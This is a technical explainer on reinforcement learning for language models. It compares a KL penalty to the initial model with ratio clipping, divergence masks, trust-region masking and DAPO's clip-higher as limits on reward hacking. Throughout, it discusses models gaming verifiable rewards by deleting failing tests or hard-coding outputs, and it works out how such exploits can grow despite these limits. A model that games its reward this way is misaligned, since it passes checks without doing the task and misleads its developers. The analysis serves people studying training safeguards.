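# Clipping, reference resets and entropy control as substitutes for a KL penalty

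## What a KL penalty to the initial model protects against

In the reinforcement learning stage of language-model training, the model writes its own responses, a scoring procedure gives each one a number called the reward, and an optimiser adjusts the model to make high-reward responses more likely. This stage follows pretraining, where the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text, and often fine-tuning on example responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a reward model, a second network trained on people's choices between pairs of responses. For mathematics and programming, developers can instead use a verifiable reward, which comes from checking the final answer or running tests on the code.

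Reward models and test suites are proxies for the behavior that training is meant to produce. A model in training can gain reward through errors in the reward model or gaps in the tests, which is called reward hacking. RLHF recipes therefore penalized the model's distance from its starting point, measured as a KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence. Many recipes for reasoning models, including DAPO, have since dropped this penalty.

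### The training loop

In each round of training, the model samples several responses to each prompt in a batch, and the reward model or checker scores them. The optimiser then raises the probability of the tokens in responses that scored better than expected and lowers it for the rest. The difference between the score and the expected score is the advantage. PPO (proximal policy optimization), the usual algorithm in RLHF, trains an extra network to estimate the expected score. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), common in reasoning work, uses the average score of the responses to the same prompt. The optimiser often makes several updates on one batch before the model samples the next.

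Researchers call the model a policy, meaning a probability distribution over next tokens and so over whole responses. Besides the current policy π, three others matter:

- The initial model is the one from which reinforcement learning starts.
- The old policy, π_old, is the recent copy that generated the current batch. A new copy replaces it at every sampling round.
- The reference policy, π_ref, is the copy from which the KL penalty measures distance. It is the initial model unless the developers move it during training.

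Training without a KL penalty saves memory because it doesn't require a reference policy. RLHF with PPO normally holds four models in memory at once (the policy, the reference, the reward model and the expected-score network), as Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*.

### KL divergence and the penalised objective

For a given prompt, the KL divergence of the policy from the reference is a sum over all possible responses y:

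KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y) ln( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

The KL divergence between the policy π and the initial model π_ref is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. It is zero when the two distributions agree and infinite if π gives any probability to a response that has zero probability under π_ref. Summing over all possible responses is infeasible, so the trainer samples responses from the policy, computes each one's log-probability under both models and averages the difference. The divergence over a whole response equals the expected sum of the per-token divergences.

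The KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. With the policy first, as here, it is large when the policy puts substantial probability on outputs that are unlikely under the reference. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls this order the reverse KL. With the reference first, the divergence is large when the policy puts very little probability on outputs that are common under the reference.

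The penalised objective is the expected reward minus β times the divergence:

J(π) = E[r(y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref)

Wang and colleagues derive that, with a KL penalty, the gradient weights each sampled response y by r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)). The penalty reduces the reward of a response that has become more likely than it was under the reference, by an amount that grows with the drift, and adds to the reward of one that has become less likely. It therefore pulls the policy toward the reference as long as the two differ.

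The policy that maximises this objective has a closed form:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as Bayesian updating, with the reference as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence. The formula is the same for human-preference and verifiable rewards, though PPO and GRPO only approximate the objective behind it, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes.

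At the optimum of the KL-penalized objective, two responses with equal reward keep the ratio of probabilities they had under π_ref. Suppose the initial model solves a problem honestly in 10% of its attempts and hacks the reward by gaming the checker in 0.01%, and both earn full reward. The exploit is then still a thousand times rarer than the honest solution at the optimum, whatever the value of β. If the model cannot solve the problem at all, only the exploit earns reward, and its probability at the optimum depends on β.

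*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives the usual rationale for the penalty in RLHF, that it keeps the policy's output close to the reward model's training data, where the reward model's errors are small. A verifiable reward has no training data, so that argument does not carry over directly, but a more general one does. If the initial model hardly ever deletes failing tests or hard-codes expected outputs, a policy close enough to it will hardly ever do so either, and how close it must be can be calculated.

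### What a KL bound guarantees about rare events

Take any event that a response can exhibit, such as tampering with the tests. Let it have probability p under the initial model and q under the trained one. Then

KL(π‖π_ref) ≥ q ln(q/p) + (1−q) ln((1−q)/(1−p))

The right-hand side is the divergence that remains when we record only whether the event occurred in a response. Discarding information can never increase a KL divergence, a result called the data-processing inequality. *Fano's inequality for random variables* (Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz, 2017) uses it to derive a cruder bound that is easier to use, which is that q is at most (KL + ln 2)/ln(1/p).

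With p = 0.0001 and q = 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.5 × ln 5,000 + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9999), or about 3.9 nats. So if the initial model tampered in one of every ten thousand responses, any KL bound below 3.9 nats excludes a policy that tampers in half of them. Smaller increases require much less divergence. Reaching a rate of one in ten requires at least 0.6 nats, and reaching one in a hundred requires at least 0.04.

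Best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the initial model and keeps the one with the highest reward, gives a sense of scale. Its KL divergence from that model is at most ln n − (n−1)/n, a bound that *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves under weaker assumptions than earlier work. By this formula, 3.9 nats corresponds to keeping the best of about 135 samples, which is not an extreme amount of selection.

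A KL penalty heavily penalizes a policy for producing text that is very improbable under the initial model. Kwa and colleagues searched for token strings that an open reward model, Starling 7B-alpha, would overrate. They then considered a policy that matches Llama 2-chat 99% of the time and emits the best such string in the remaining 1%. Llama 2-chat assigns that string a log-probability of about −1,340, so the policy's KL divergence would be 13.35 nats, for a gain in average reward of about 0.026. Total variation, the share of probability that has moved, would be about 0.01, and it would be just as small if the 1% went to a behaviour the model already showed occasionally. KL divergence's sensitivity to rarity is the main reason to prefer it as a safety measure.

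A bound of K nats on KL divergence from the initial model still lets the policy turn any event with initial probability above e^(−K) into a certainty. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) gives an example with one rare option, two common ones and a bound of ln 2, about 0.69 nats. The bound keeps the rare option rare, but it lets the policy move almost all its probability to whichever common option the learned reward overrates. Staying close to the initial model therefore does little to restrain bad habits that model already has.

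It is also not obvious which behaviours are rare under a language model. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) trained an agent on top of the Mixtral base model to play a teacher in a chat, with a reward for positive sentiment in the student's replies. They capped the total KL divergence from the base model over the episode. With a cap of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing, since an empty exchange scores as neutral. With a cap of 10 nats, it moved partly towards this behaviour. GPT-3.5-turbo, used as a judge, preferred the base model's transcripts to the 20-nat agent's in 88.7% of comparisons and to the 10-nat agent's in 84.7%.

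Ten nats of KL divergence is enough to make certain any behaviour to which the initial model gives a probability above about 1 in 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers stay silent even that often when a student confides in them. Their explanation is that a model trained to imitate people has to leave some probability on simple behaviours that people never show, and reinforcement learning finds them. Most of the divergence came from the first few replies, and staying silent after that added very little. They therefore advise practitioners to measure total KL divergence rather than divergence per token.

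The objective averages the divergence over prompts, so the mean can be 0.1 nats even if the divergence is 10 nats on one prompt in a hundred.

### A penalty is much weaker than a bound

Cohen and colleagues used a hard KL budget because the ordinary penalty, with a fixed β, no longer restrained the agent once it found a strategy with enough reward. When β was large enough to prevent this, the agent learned nothing.

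The limit that a penalty does imply follows from comparing the trained policy with the reference itself, whose divergence is zero; *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) takes the same step in its proofs. If π scores at least as well as π_ref on the penalised objective, then β KL(π‖π_ref) is no larger than the gain in expected reward, and that gain is no larger than the range of the reward. Hence

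KL(π‖π_ref) ≤ (reward range)/β

A pass/fail reward has a range of 1, so with β = 0.001 the KL limit is 1,000 nats. This limit can restrain only events whose probability under the initial model is below about 10^(−434). A policy could always answer a prompt with the same 2,000-token text and stay within the limit if the initial model gave that text's tokens a geometric mean probability above 0.61.

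The limit is a ceiling, and the optimum usually lies well below it. That does not help much with exploits. Take a prompt on which an exploit has initial probability 0.0001 and earns 1, while every other response earns 0. The optimal-policy formula then gives these values:

| β | Limit, 1/β (nats) | Exploit probability at the optimum | KL at the optimum (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 | 1.5% | 0.06 |
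| 0.1 | 10 | 69% | 5.7 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 99.998% | 9.2 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | practically 100% | 9.2 |

The exploit goes from rare to near-certain within a factor of four in β. At β = 0.001, the total penalty for raising its probability from one in ten thousand to certainty is 9.2 × 0.001, less than one hundredth of the reward gained. A penalty this small may still steady training, but it gives no meaningful protection against an exploit the policy has found.

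Lambert's *Lecture 10*, from a course on post-training, says the first RLHF paper on language models set a target for the divergence and used a controller to adjust the KL coefficient β. The controller raised β by up to 2% per step when the policy was too far from the initial model and lowered it when the policy was too close. This makes the penalty act somewhat like a soft bound on the divergence. Lambert says that practitioners later went back to a small fixed β (0.05 in the open-instruct training code) and that many reasoning recipes use no KL term.

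The nominal β can be a misleading measure of the KL penalty's strength, because GRPO usually divides advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If half the responses pass, the standard deviation is 0.5, so dividing by it widens the gap between pass and fail from 1 to 2 and halves the penalty's weight relative to the reward. If one response in sixteen passes, the gap is about 4.1 and the penalty has about a quarter of its original relative weight. Normalisation therefore weakens the penalty most on hard prompts, where an exploit may be the only response that passes.

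GRPO averages over tokens by dividing both the reward term and the KL penalty by the response's length. This doesn't change the trade-off between them when all responses are the same length, but when lengths differ, long responses have less weight in both terms and no single β describes the trade-off. An implementation that averages only the penalty, leaving each response's reward undivided, effectively divides β by the length. For a 1,000-token response, a β of 0.001 then becomes a coefficient of one millionth on the divergence of the whole response.

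GRPO estimates the KL divergence by computing y − ln y − 1 for each sampled token, where y is the token's probability under the reference divided by its probability under the current policy. The average of this quantity equals the KL divergence if the tokens come from the current policy, but GRPO samples them from the old policy. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that each term then needs an importance weight, the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the old one. GRPO omits this weight, so its gradient is generally not the gradient of the objective it appears to optimise.

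Leaving out the weight changes the gradient even on the first update after sampling, when the two policies coincide and the weight equals 1, because the weight still depends on the parameters. Differentiating y − ln y − 1 alone and averaging over the current policy's tokens gives the gradient of KL(π_ref‖π), the divergence in the opposite order. The opposite order lacks most of the sensitivity to rarity that was the reason for choosing the usual one. Raising a token's probability from one in ten thousand to one half gives a divergence of 3.9 nats in the usual order and 0.69 in the opposite one. If the token started at one in a billion, these become 9.7 and 0.69.

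### Why a bound does not make a reward safe to optimise

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) argues that even a tight, strictly enforced bound generally would not make the reward safe to maximise within it. The paper defines a proxy reward and a true reward as hackable on a set of policies if moving from one policy in the set to another can raise the proxy while lowering the true reward. A reward is trivial on the set if all policies in it score the same, and two rewards are equivalent if they rank all the policies identically.

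Their Theorem 1 applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, which roughly means the set has some volume in the space of all policies. On such a set, a proxy that ranks policies at all differently from the true reward is hackable, unless one of the two rewards gives every policy in the set the same value. The theorem holds for any finite environment, however it behaves, as long as rewards depend on the current state and action. Text generation with a finite vocabulary and a maximum length meets these conditions if the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far.

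A KL ball, the set of policies within K nats of the initial model, contains an open set for every K above zero. Language models give every token some positive probability, so all policies sufficiently near the initial model lie inside the ball. Shrinking the ball therefore never removes hackability. Skalse and colleagues prove the same for the set of nearly optimal policies under a reward and the set of nearly deterministic policies. For finite sets of policies, however, there are non-trivial unhackable pairs of reward functions that are not equivalent, given a small extra condition that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) supplies.

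A neural network can reach only a thin slice of the space of all policies, too thin to contain an open set, and Skalse and colleagues show by example that infinite sets without volume may or may not be hackable. However, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* traces hackability to gradients, and its reasoning also works in the space of a network's parameters. If some direction raises one reward and lowers the other, a small step each way along it produces two policies that the rewards rank in opposite order. Such a step exists in any ball, however small, unless the gradients of the proxy and the true reward point in exactly the same direction.

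A KL bound does limit the possible loss of true reward. If the true reward has a range of 1, a policy within K nats of the initial model can fall below it by at most √(K/2) in expected true reward, by the inequality Mroueh uses for bounded rewards. At 0.02 nats the possible loss is 0.1. From 2 nats upward this limit excludes nothing, and only the rare-event inequality is still informative. The limit also requires the reward to have a finite range. Kwa and colleagues prove that if a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme overestimates are not very rare, some policies reach arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no divergence and no gain in true quality. A pass/fail reward is bounded, so it cannot produce this failure.

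Hackability is also only a possibility. Skalse and colleagues stress that it is far from a guarantee that training will find the bad policy, and they call their own definition arguably too strict. Whether hacking occurs depends on where the optimiser goes and how far, which makes limits on its movement worth comparing even if none of them makes the reward safe. Four questions bring out the differences between a KL penalty and the mechanisms that remain in recipes without one:

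1. From which policy does the mechanism measure distance? For a KL penalty with a fixed reference, it is the initial model.
2. Does the limit cover the whole distribution or only the sampled tokens? The KL divergence covers every response the policy might give, although the trainer estimates it from samples.
3. Does the limit hold over the whole run? A penalty with a fixed reference applies at every update, and its reference point does not move.
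4. Does anything pull the policy back once it is outside? The penalty does, with a strength proportional to β, and at β = 0.001 that is very little.

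## What ratio clipping limits within one update

Recipes that drop the KL penalty usually keep ratio clipping, which is meant to limit how far the policy moves from the old policy. Clipping has a different purpose from the penalty. After the first update on a batch, the policy is no longer the one that generated the responses, and each further update makes those responses less reliable for estimating which changes would raise the reward. The policies close enough to the old one for these estimates to be reliable form a trust region. PPO's predecessor, trust region policy optimization (TRPO), explicitly limited the KL divergence between the new and old policies, which required computationally intensive second-order calculations. PPO replaces that limit with a simple test on each sampled token.

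### The clipped objective, case by case

For a sampled token, let r be the probability ratio, which is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the old one, given the same preceding text. With A for the advantage, the objective is

L = E[ min( r·A, clip(r, 1−ε, 1+ε)·A ) ]

where the clip function moves r to the nearer limit if r lies outside them. The usual ε is 0.2, which puts the limits at 0.8 and 1.2, though some recipes set the upper limit further from 1 than the lower one. GRPO uses the same objective and gives every token of a response the same advantage. The token's own gradient then has these effects on its probability:

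| Advantage | Ratio below 0.8 | Ratio from 0.8 to 1.2 | Ratio above 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | raises it | raises it | none |
| Negative | none | lowers it | lowers it |

The gradient vanishes only when the token has passed a limit in the direction that the advantage favours. In the other two cases outside the limits, the token has moved the wrong way, for instance because updates on other tokens changed its probability. The minimum then selects the unclipped term, so the gradient remains and moves the ratio back towards 1. Without the minimum, these tokens would lose their gradient too. Wang, He and colleagues (2019) tested that version in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* and found that it performed extremely badly.

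These corrections vary a lot in strength because the gradient of r·A is r·A times the gradient of the token's log-probability. A token with a negative advantage and a ratio of 10 gets ten times the usual push, and this factor has no upper limit. A token with a positive advantage and a ratio of 0.1 gets only a tenth of the usual push.

The clipped objective doesn't pull a ratio back once it has passed a limit in the direction the advantage favours. A token with a positive advantage has zero gradient whether its ratio is 1.3 or 13. If the ratio has passed a limit in the wrong direction, the gradient does move it back, but that correction comes from the reward. It pushes the ratio past 1, the value at the old policy, and on to the opposite limit.

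*KLip-PPO* (Colletti and Holzinger, 2026) proves that the clipped gradient equals the gradient of a KL penalty with a separate coefficient for each sample. The coefficient is zero except in the two cases where clipping acts. In those cases, the penalty's gradient exactly cancels the reward's gradient. On five simulated robot-control tasks, the two versions gave indistinguishable training curves. The result mostly restates clipping in another form, and for clipped tokens with a positive advantage the coefficient is negative, which is the opposite of a penalty. The identity does confirm that clipping can cancel the reward's gradient but never reverse it.

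Clipping has no effect on the first update on each batch because the current and old policies are still identical. Every ratio is 1, and both terms of the minimum have the same gradient. If the trainer makes only one update per batch, ε has no effect, and only the learning rate and the optimiser determine the size of each step.

Many trainers split a batch into minibatches and go through it once. Each response then contributes to a single update, and any change in its tokens' ratios before that update comes from earlier updates on other responses. If clipping removes a token's gradient in that single update, the token contributes nothing to training in that round.

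### Clipped ratios keep moving

Theorem 2 of Wang and colleagues shows that a token's ratio can move further past the limit even after clipping has removed that token's own gradient. The optimiser follows the combined gradient of the whole batch, which may still push the clipped token's ratio outward. A small enough step does this when ⟨∇L, ∇r⟩·A > 0, where ∇L is the gradient of the whole objective, r is the token's ratio and A is its advantage. The proof applies the chain rule once. The condition can hold because other samples have similar gradients, or because momentum carries earlier gradients into later steps.

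Failures of this kind were common in their experiments. Across a million samples from benchmark control tasks, the condition held in 25% to 45% of cases, depending on the task. Ratios exceeded 4 on almost all tasks, although the upper limit was 1.2.

Those policies controlled simulated robots, so the percentages don't carry over to language models, but the mechanism does. All tokens share the model's parameters, and responses to the same prompt tend to repeat each other's phrases, so a clipped token will often have close copies elsewhere in the batch that are not clipped and can still change its probability.

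### The tokens that the trainer did not sample

Even if every sampled token's ratio stayed within its limits, the probabilities of other tokens could still change. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* shows in Theorem 3 that, with at least three possible tokens, KL(π_old‖π) can be infinite while the sampled token's ratio is within the limits. In the proof, the sampled token's probability stays in range while another token's probability falls to zero. A language model never assigns a probability of exactly zero, so its divergence would be finite but could be arbitrarily large.

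The theorem puts the old policy first in the KL divergence, as TRPO does. The other order, which the RLHF penalty uses, has the same problem. Suppose the old policy gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.4999 and 0.0001, and the trainer samples the first. If an update swaps the probabilities of the other two, the sampled token's ratio is still 1, but KL(π‖π_old) at that position is about 4.3 nats. Clipping on the sampled token would not prevent this swap, though training is unlikely to produce one so extreme in one round.

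Sun, Kurin and colleagues (2022) reply in *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* that TRPO's improvement guarantee relies on total variation, which a limit on the ratios does limit. Their Proposition 4.1 assumes that every ratio lies between M₁ and M₂, for all tokens in all contexts. Total variation is then at most the smaller of 1/M₁ − 1 and M₂ − 1, which is 0.2 for limits of 0.8 and 1.2.

This answers Theorem 3 but not Theorem 2, because clipping does not keep the ratios in range. Sun and colleagues measured the ratios on Ant, a simulated walking robot, with a clipping range of 0.1 and a learning rate that decayed over the run. They ranged from about 0.007 to 4.5. With ratios like these, the proposition's limit on total variation is above 1, which rules nothing out because total variation can never exceed 1. More passes over each batch made the ratios grow further. Their algorithm drops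 clipping and instead stops updating on a batch once the average of |r − 1| passes a threshold. It outperformed PPO on many control tasks.

Limiting how far ratios can rise is not enough to keep KL divergence small. KL(π‖π_old) at one position is the average of ln r over tokens drawn from the current policy. If no ratio in the vocabulary could exceed 1.2 but all could fall freely, the divergence could reach ln 1.2, or about 0.18 nats. This would happen if the policy cut to zero the probability of tokens that together held a sixth of the total and multiplied the probability of every other token by 1.2. If it did so at every position in a 10,000-token response, the total would be about 1,800 nats.

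If every ratio also stayed above 0.8, the maximum would be about 0.02 nats a token, or 200 nats for the whole response. The test-tampering example in the previous section needed only 3.9 nats. So even if clipping worked perfectly on every token in the vocabulary, a single sampling round could in principle produce far more divergence than any bound that protects against rare exploits allows.

### Clipping as a one-sample test of total variation

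Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, start from an identity that links the ratio to total variation:

D = ½ E[ |r − 1| ]

Here D is the total variation between the two next-token distributions, and the average is over tokens drawn from the old policy. If all ratios are between 0.8 and 1.2, D is therefore at most 0.1, which is half of what Proposition 4.1 gives. PPO's test compares |r − 1| with ε only for the token that the trainer sampled, so in effect it estimates the average from a single draw.

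A sampled token's ratio can be a misleading measure of how far the policy has moved, depending on how common the token was. Qi and colleagues compare a rare token whose probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 with a common one whose probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80. The rare token's ratio is 100, far outside the clipping limits, but its probability has changed by only 0.0099. The common token's ratio is 0.808, just inside the limits, but its probability has changed by 0.19, about 19 times as much. KL divergence from the old policy is also larger for the common token, at 0.43 nats against 0.04 for the rare one, if we count only the sampled token against everything else.

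The upper limit never affects tokens that start with a probability above about 0.83, because reaching a ratio of 1.2 would require a probability above 1.

Qi and colleagues also tested whether clipping rare tokens slows learning. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with GRPO and removed the clipping limits for tokens whose probability under the old policy was below 0.1, which made training substantially more efficient. In the baseline run, the clipped tokens mostly had probabilities below 0.15.

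### Masks based on divergence

Divergence proximal policy optimization (DPPO) replaces PPO's limit on the ratio with a limit on the divergence between the two next-token distributions. It blocks an update only if that divergence exceeds a threshold δ and, as in PPO, the update would move the sampled token's ratio further from 1.

Computing that divergence over the whole vocabulary would take too much memory. The simplest version of DPPO therefore treats all unsampled tokens as one, which reduces total variation to |π(token) − π_old(token)|. Another version tracks the 20 most probable tokens separately. Both can underestimate the true divergence, and they performed about equally well in training.

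Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*, point out that the simple version limits the ratio to 1 ± δ/π_old(token), which is a wide range for rare tokens and a narrow one for common tokens. At the recommended δ of 0.15, a token with probability 0.99 can fall to 0.84 before the mask acts, while a token with probability 0.0001 can rise to 0.15, a factor of 1,500. The KL version is hardly stricter, because it uses KL(π_old ‖ π_new), which is not very sensitive to how rare a token is under the old policy. With the same threshold, it would let the rare token rise to about 0.14.

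DPPO's tradeoff may well be right for stable and fast learning, but it is the wrong one for limiting reward hacking. The main safety argument for a KL penalty was its sensitivity to outputs that were rare at the start. Ratio clipping is a flawed estimate of total variation, but it slows the growth of rare tokens, and DPPO removes most of that limit.

DPPO also has no pull back towards the old policy, since a blocked token simply has a gradient of zero. Yao and colleagues replace the mask with a quadratic penalty, in a method they call DRPO. It multiplies each token's gradient by

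w = 1 − s·|π(token) − π_old(token)|/δ

where s is +1 if the update moves the token away from its old probability and −1 if it moves it back. Past the threshold, w is negative for outward moves and the gradient reverses. Truly PPO had proposed a similar reversal, called rollback, in 2019.

DRPO matched or beat the best baseline accuracy across six combinations of model and numerical precision. Performance was about the same when the penalty applied only outside DPPO's trust region, so most of the gain seems to come from pulling probabilities back after they leave that region. The paper gives DRPO's threshold δ as 12.5, but a probability can't shift by more than 1, so no gradient would ever reverse at that value. Presumably 12.5 is the strength of the penalty.

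DPPO's test of direction also has a weakness, because it uses only the sampled token, while the divergence depends on the whole distribution. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL*, predict from the gradient whether the divergence itself will grow, and block the update if it will. They checked both tests against one real update, with 61 random seeds and 1,024 responses per seed. About 1,435 tokens per seed were outside the trust region, and the two tests disagreed on about 82 of them.

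Among the disputed tokens that each test let through, 36.9% moved further out under DPPO's test and 34.2% under the new one. Disputed tokens are the hard cases, so the rates for all tokens may be quite different. Still, 34.2% is high for a test that uses the derivative of the right quantity. Zhou and colleagues note that the new test predicts the effect of one token's gradient, while the real update combines the gradients of the whole batch. This is the same mechanism as in Theorem 2, but in language models.

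### Two engines, two old policies

In practice, the old policy is two slightly different distributions, because one program generates the responses and another computes the gradients, and their probabilities differ even with identical parameters. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists the causes. The programs add floating-point numbers in different orders, and the generating program may store intermediate results at lower precision. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through a few of many subnetworks, and a tiny numerical difference can change which ones.

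If the trainer takes the denominator of the ratio from the generating program, ratios differ from 1 before any update, and clipping can act on numerical noise. The noise is worst for rare tokens. Suppose a token had probability 0.001 when the model generated it and the training program puts it at 0.9. The ratio is 900, and with a negative advantage the clipped objective leaves it alone, so the gradient is 900 times too large. (Li and colleagues give this example with the two probabilities the other way round, but that makes the ratio 1/900 and does little harm.)

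Many open-source trainers avoid this by recomputing the old probabilities with the training program. Ratios then start at exactly 1, but the trust region surrounds a policy that did not generate the data. To test the effect, Qi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve at least some of the time, so a stable algorithm should approach 100% accuracy. Without a trust region, or with clipping around the recomputed policy, the gap between the two programs' probabilities grew until performance collapsed. DPPO stayed stable when it measured distance from the generating program's policy but collapsed when they switched it to the recomputed one.

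They also looked for the smallest intervention that would prevent the collapse. Blocking updates on tokens with a negative advantage whose probability had already fallen by 0.5 or more was enough. These made up at most 0.5% of updates. Blocking only falls of 0.8 or more did not prevent the collapse.

This result favors ratio clipping more than the rest of the paper does. A token whose probability has fallen by 0.5 has a ratio of at most 0.5, so an ordinary lower limit of 0.8 would also block all of these updates, provided the ratio's denominator is the generating program's probability. That was not always enough in larger runs. Qi and colleagues used the generating program's probabilities for all methods in those runs, but GRPO with a raised upper limit was still unstable on a 30-billion-parameter reasoning model. Zhou and colleagues saw it collapse in two low-precision settings where the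 divergence masks stayed stable.

With learned reward models, DPPO raised the reward faster than GRPO and to a higher final level. That alone is not evidence of better answers, because reward hacking would also raise the reward. Qi and colleagues also report a length-controlled win rate of 80.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0, which is somewhat more reassuring because it is a separate comparison of chat responses.

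### The improvement guarantee at 10,000 tokens

The theoretical case for a trust region is a guarantee that the true reward goes up if the objective goes up by enough. Qi and colleagues derive a version for language models:

J(π) − J(π_old) ≥ L′ − 2ξT(T−1)D²

J is the expected reward, L′ the improvement that the objective predicts before clipping, ξ the largest absolute reward, T the response length and D the largest total variation at any position. The error term arises because the objective counts each token's change separately, although a change at one token alters the context for all later ones. The error can therefore grow with the number of pairs of positions.

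If every ratio stays between 0.8 and 1.2, total variation can be at most 0.1. With D = 0.1, T = 10,000 and ξ = 1, the error term is about 2 million. A pass/fail reward can't change by more than 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. The error term would fall below 1 only if total variation stayed under 0.00007 at every position. A second version of the bound uses the average total variation and grows only linearly with length, but at an average of 0.1 it still gives an error of 4,000.

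Li and colleagues make the same complaint about the classical bound, which comes to 1,677 for 4,096 tokens even if the divergence is at most 0.0001 nats at each position. They derive several tighter bounds, the best of which is 4.1 in their worked example, assuming a KL divergence of only 0.01 nats over the whole response. Their rewards run from 0 to 1, so a bound of 4.1 on the error is still vacuous, although they describe their guarantees as non-vacuous.

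The proposed method, Trust Region Masking, drops a whole response from the update if the KL divergence at any of its tokens exceeds a threshold. The reasoning is that one token far outside the trust region makes the entire response unreliable as evidence about the current policy. The trainer stores the generating program's full output distributions, so it can compute the divergence exactly.

In experiments with Qwen3-8B-Base, ordinary clipping widened the gap between the two programs and lowered scores on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, compared with weighting tokens by their unclipped ratios. Masking kept training stable with a threshold of either 0.05 nats for the worst token or 0.001 for the average. Looser thresholds of 0.1 for the worst token and 0.002 for the average each failed alone but worked together.

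Li and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses in the method. A long response has more tokens that can break the rule, so masking discards long reasoning more often, though they propose variants that correct for length. Masking also doesn't bring the policy inside the trust region. The guarantee requires the limit to hold in every context the model can reach, so it doesn't apply when any response needs masking. They therefore use the share of responses left unmasked as a diagnostic and advise keeping it above 70%.

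Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, argue against giving every token the same limit. An early change affects everything after it, so its contribution to the error grows with the number of tokens still to come. Their method, CPPO, sets stricter limits for early tokens and also caps the average divergence over everything generated so far, so a response that has already drifted can diverge less from then on. The cap on the average replaces one of the two factors of D in the bound, and a cap of 0.01 reduces the bound from 2 million to 200,000. CPPO had the best average AIME scores in their comparison, across several model sizes, but the bound is still too large to justify the method. For responses of this length, the support for clipping and all of its replacements comes from experiments.

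### DeepSeek-R1's clip ratio of 10

Developers have also trained successfully with hardly any clipping. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports an ε of 10 for the model's first reinforcement learning stage, which puts the clipping limits at −9 and 11. A ratio is never negative, so the lower limit had no effect. The upper limit could affect only tokens whose probability had risen more than elevenfold within one sampling round, which requires an old probability below 1/11. The same stage used a KL coefficient of only 0.001.

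According to the paper, a lower ε cuts off the gradients of many tokens and makes the model worse, while a higher one can make training unstable. The training setup probably makes clipping more harmful. Each round produced 8,192 responses, which the trainer split into 16 minibatches and used once. The policy had already changed 15 times by the last minibatch, and a token clipped there had no other chance to contribute.

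The published formula defines the ratio for a whole response, but the explanation is about tokens. If the trainer used whole-response ratios, 11 would be a tight limit, because an average rise of 0.024% in each token's probability would reach it after 10,000 tokens. The remark about cutting off tokens fits per-token ratios better.

### A trust region around the old policy

The four questions from the previous section have these answers for clipping and its replacements:

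| Mechanism | Distance measured from | What the test covers | How long the limit holds | Pull back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio clipping | old policy | ratio of the sampled token | one sampling round | none |
| DPPO | old policy | approximate divergence at each sampled position | one sampling round | none |
| Trust Region Masking | old policy | full divergence at each position of a sampled response | one sampling round | none |
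| DRPO | old policy | probability shift of the sampled token | one sampling round | towards the old policy |

Better methods change the third and fifth columns. Even an exact trust region, which would measure the true divergence in every context and enforce a hard limit on it, would leave the second and fourth columns unchanged. At the next sampling round, the trainer replaces the old policy with the current one, and the distance starts again from zero. If earlier rounds have raised an exploit from 0.01% of responses to 30%, the old policy now has that 30% rate too, and the current policy can maintain it without leaving the trust region.

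## Raising the upper clip limit

With the usual limits of 0.8 and 1.2, ratio clipping tends to make a policy's responses less varied as training goes on. Clip-higher counters this by setting the upper limit further from 1 than the lower one. *DAPO* (2025), a recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University for training reasoning models, introduced clip-higher and also dropped the KL penalty.

### DAPO's separate limits

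The DAPO team first trained Qwen2.5-32B, a pretrained model from Alibaba, with ordinary GRPO. The policy's entropy, which measures how spread out its next-token distribution is, fell quickly, and some groups of responses to the same prompt became nearly identical. This is called entropy collapse, and it is a particular problem for GRPO, which learns only from differences in reward within a group.

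The paper attributes the collapse to the upper clip limit. With ε = 0.2, a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before clipping removes its gradient. For a token with probability 0.9, the limit would be 1.08, which has no effect because a probability can't exceed 1. In the team's runs, tokens clipped at the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2. DAPO therefore keeps the lower limit at 0.8 and raises the upper one from 1.2 to 1.28.

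The rule allows both tokens in the example the same proportional rise, but it doesn't limit how far the alternatives to the common token can fall. If the common token goes from 0.9 to 0.999, its ratio is only 1.11, but the combined probability of all other tokens falls a hundredfold, from 0.1 to 0.001. Clipping doesn't prevent this because it tests only the sampled token. The alternatives can therefore lose probability much faster than they can regain it. Clip-higher corrects this only slightly, by letting the rare token reach 0.0128 instead of 0.012.

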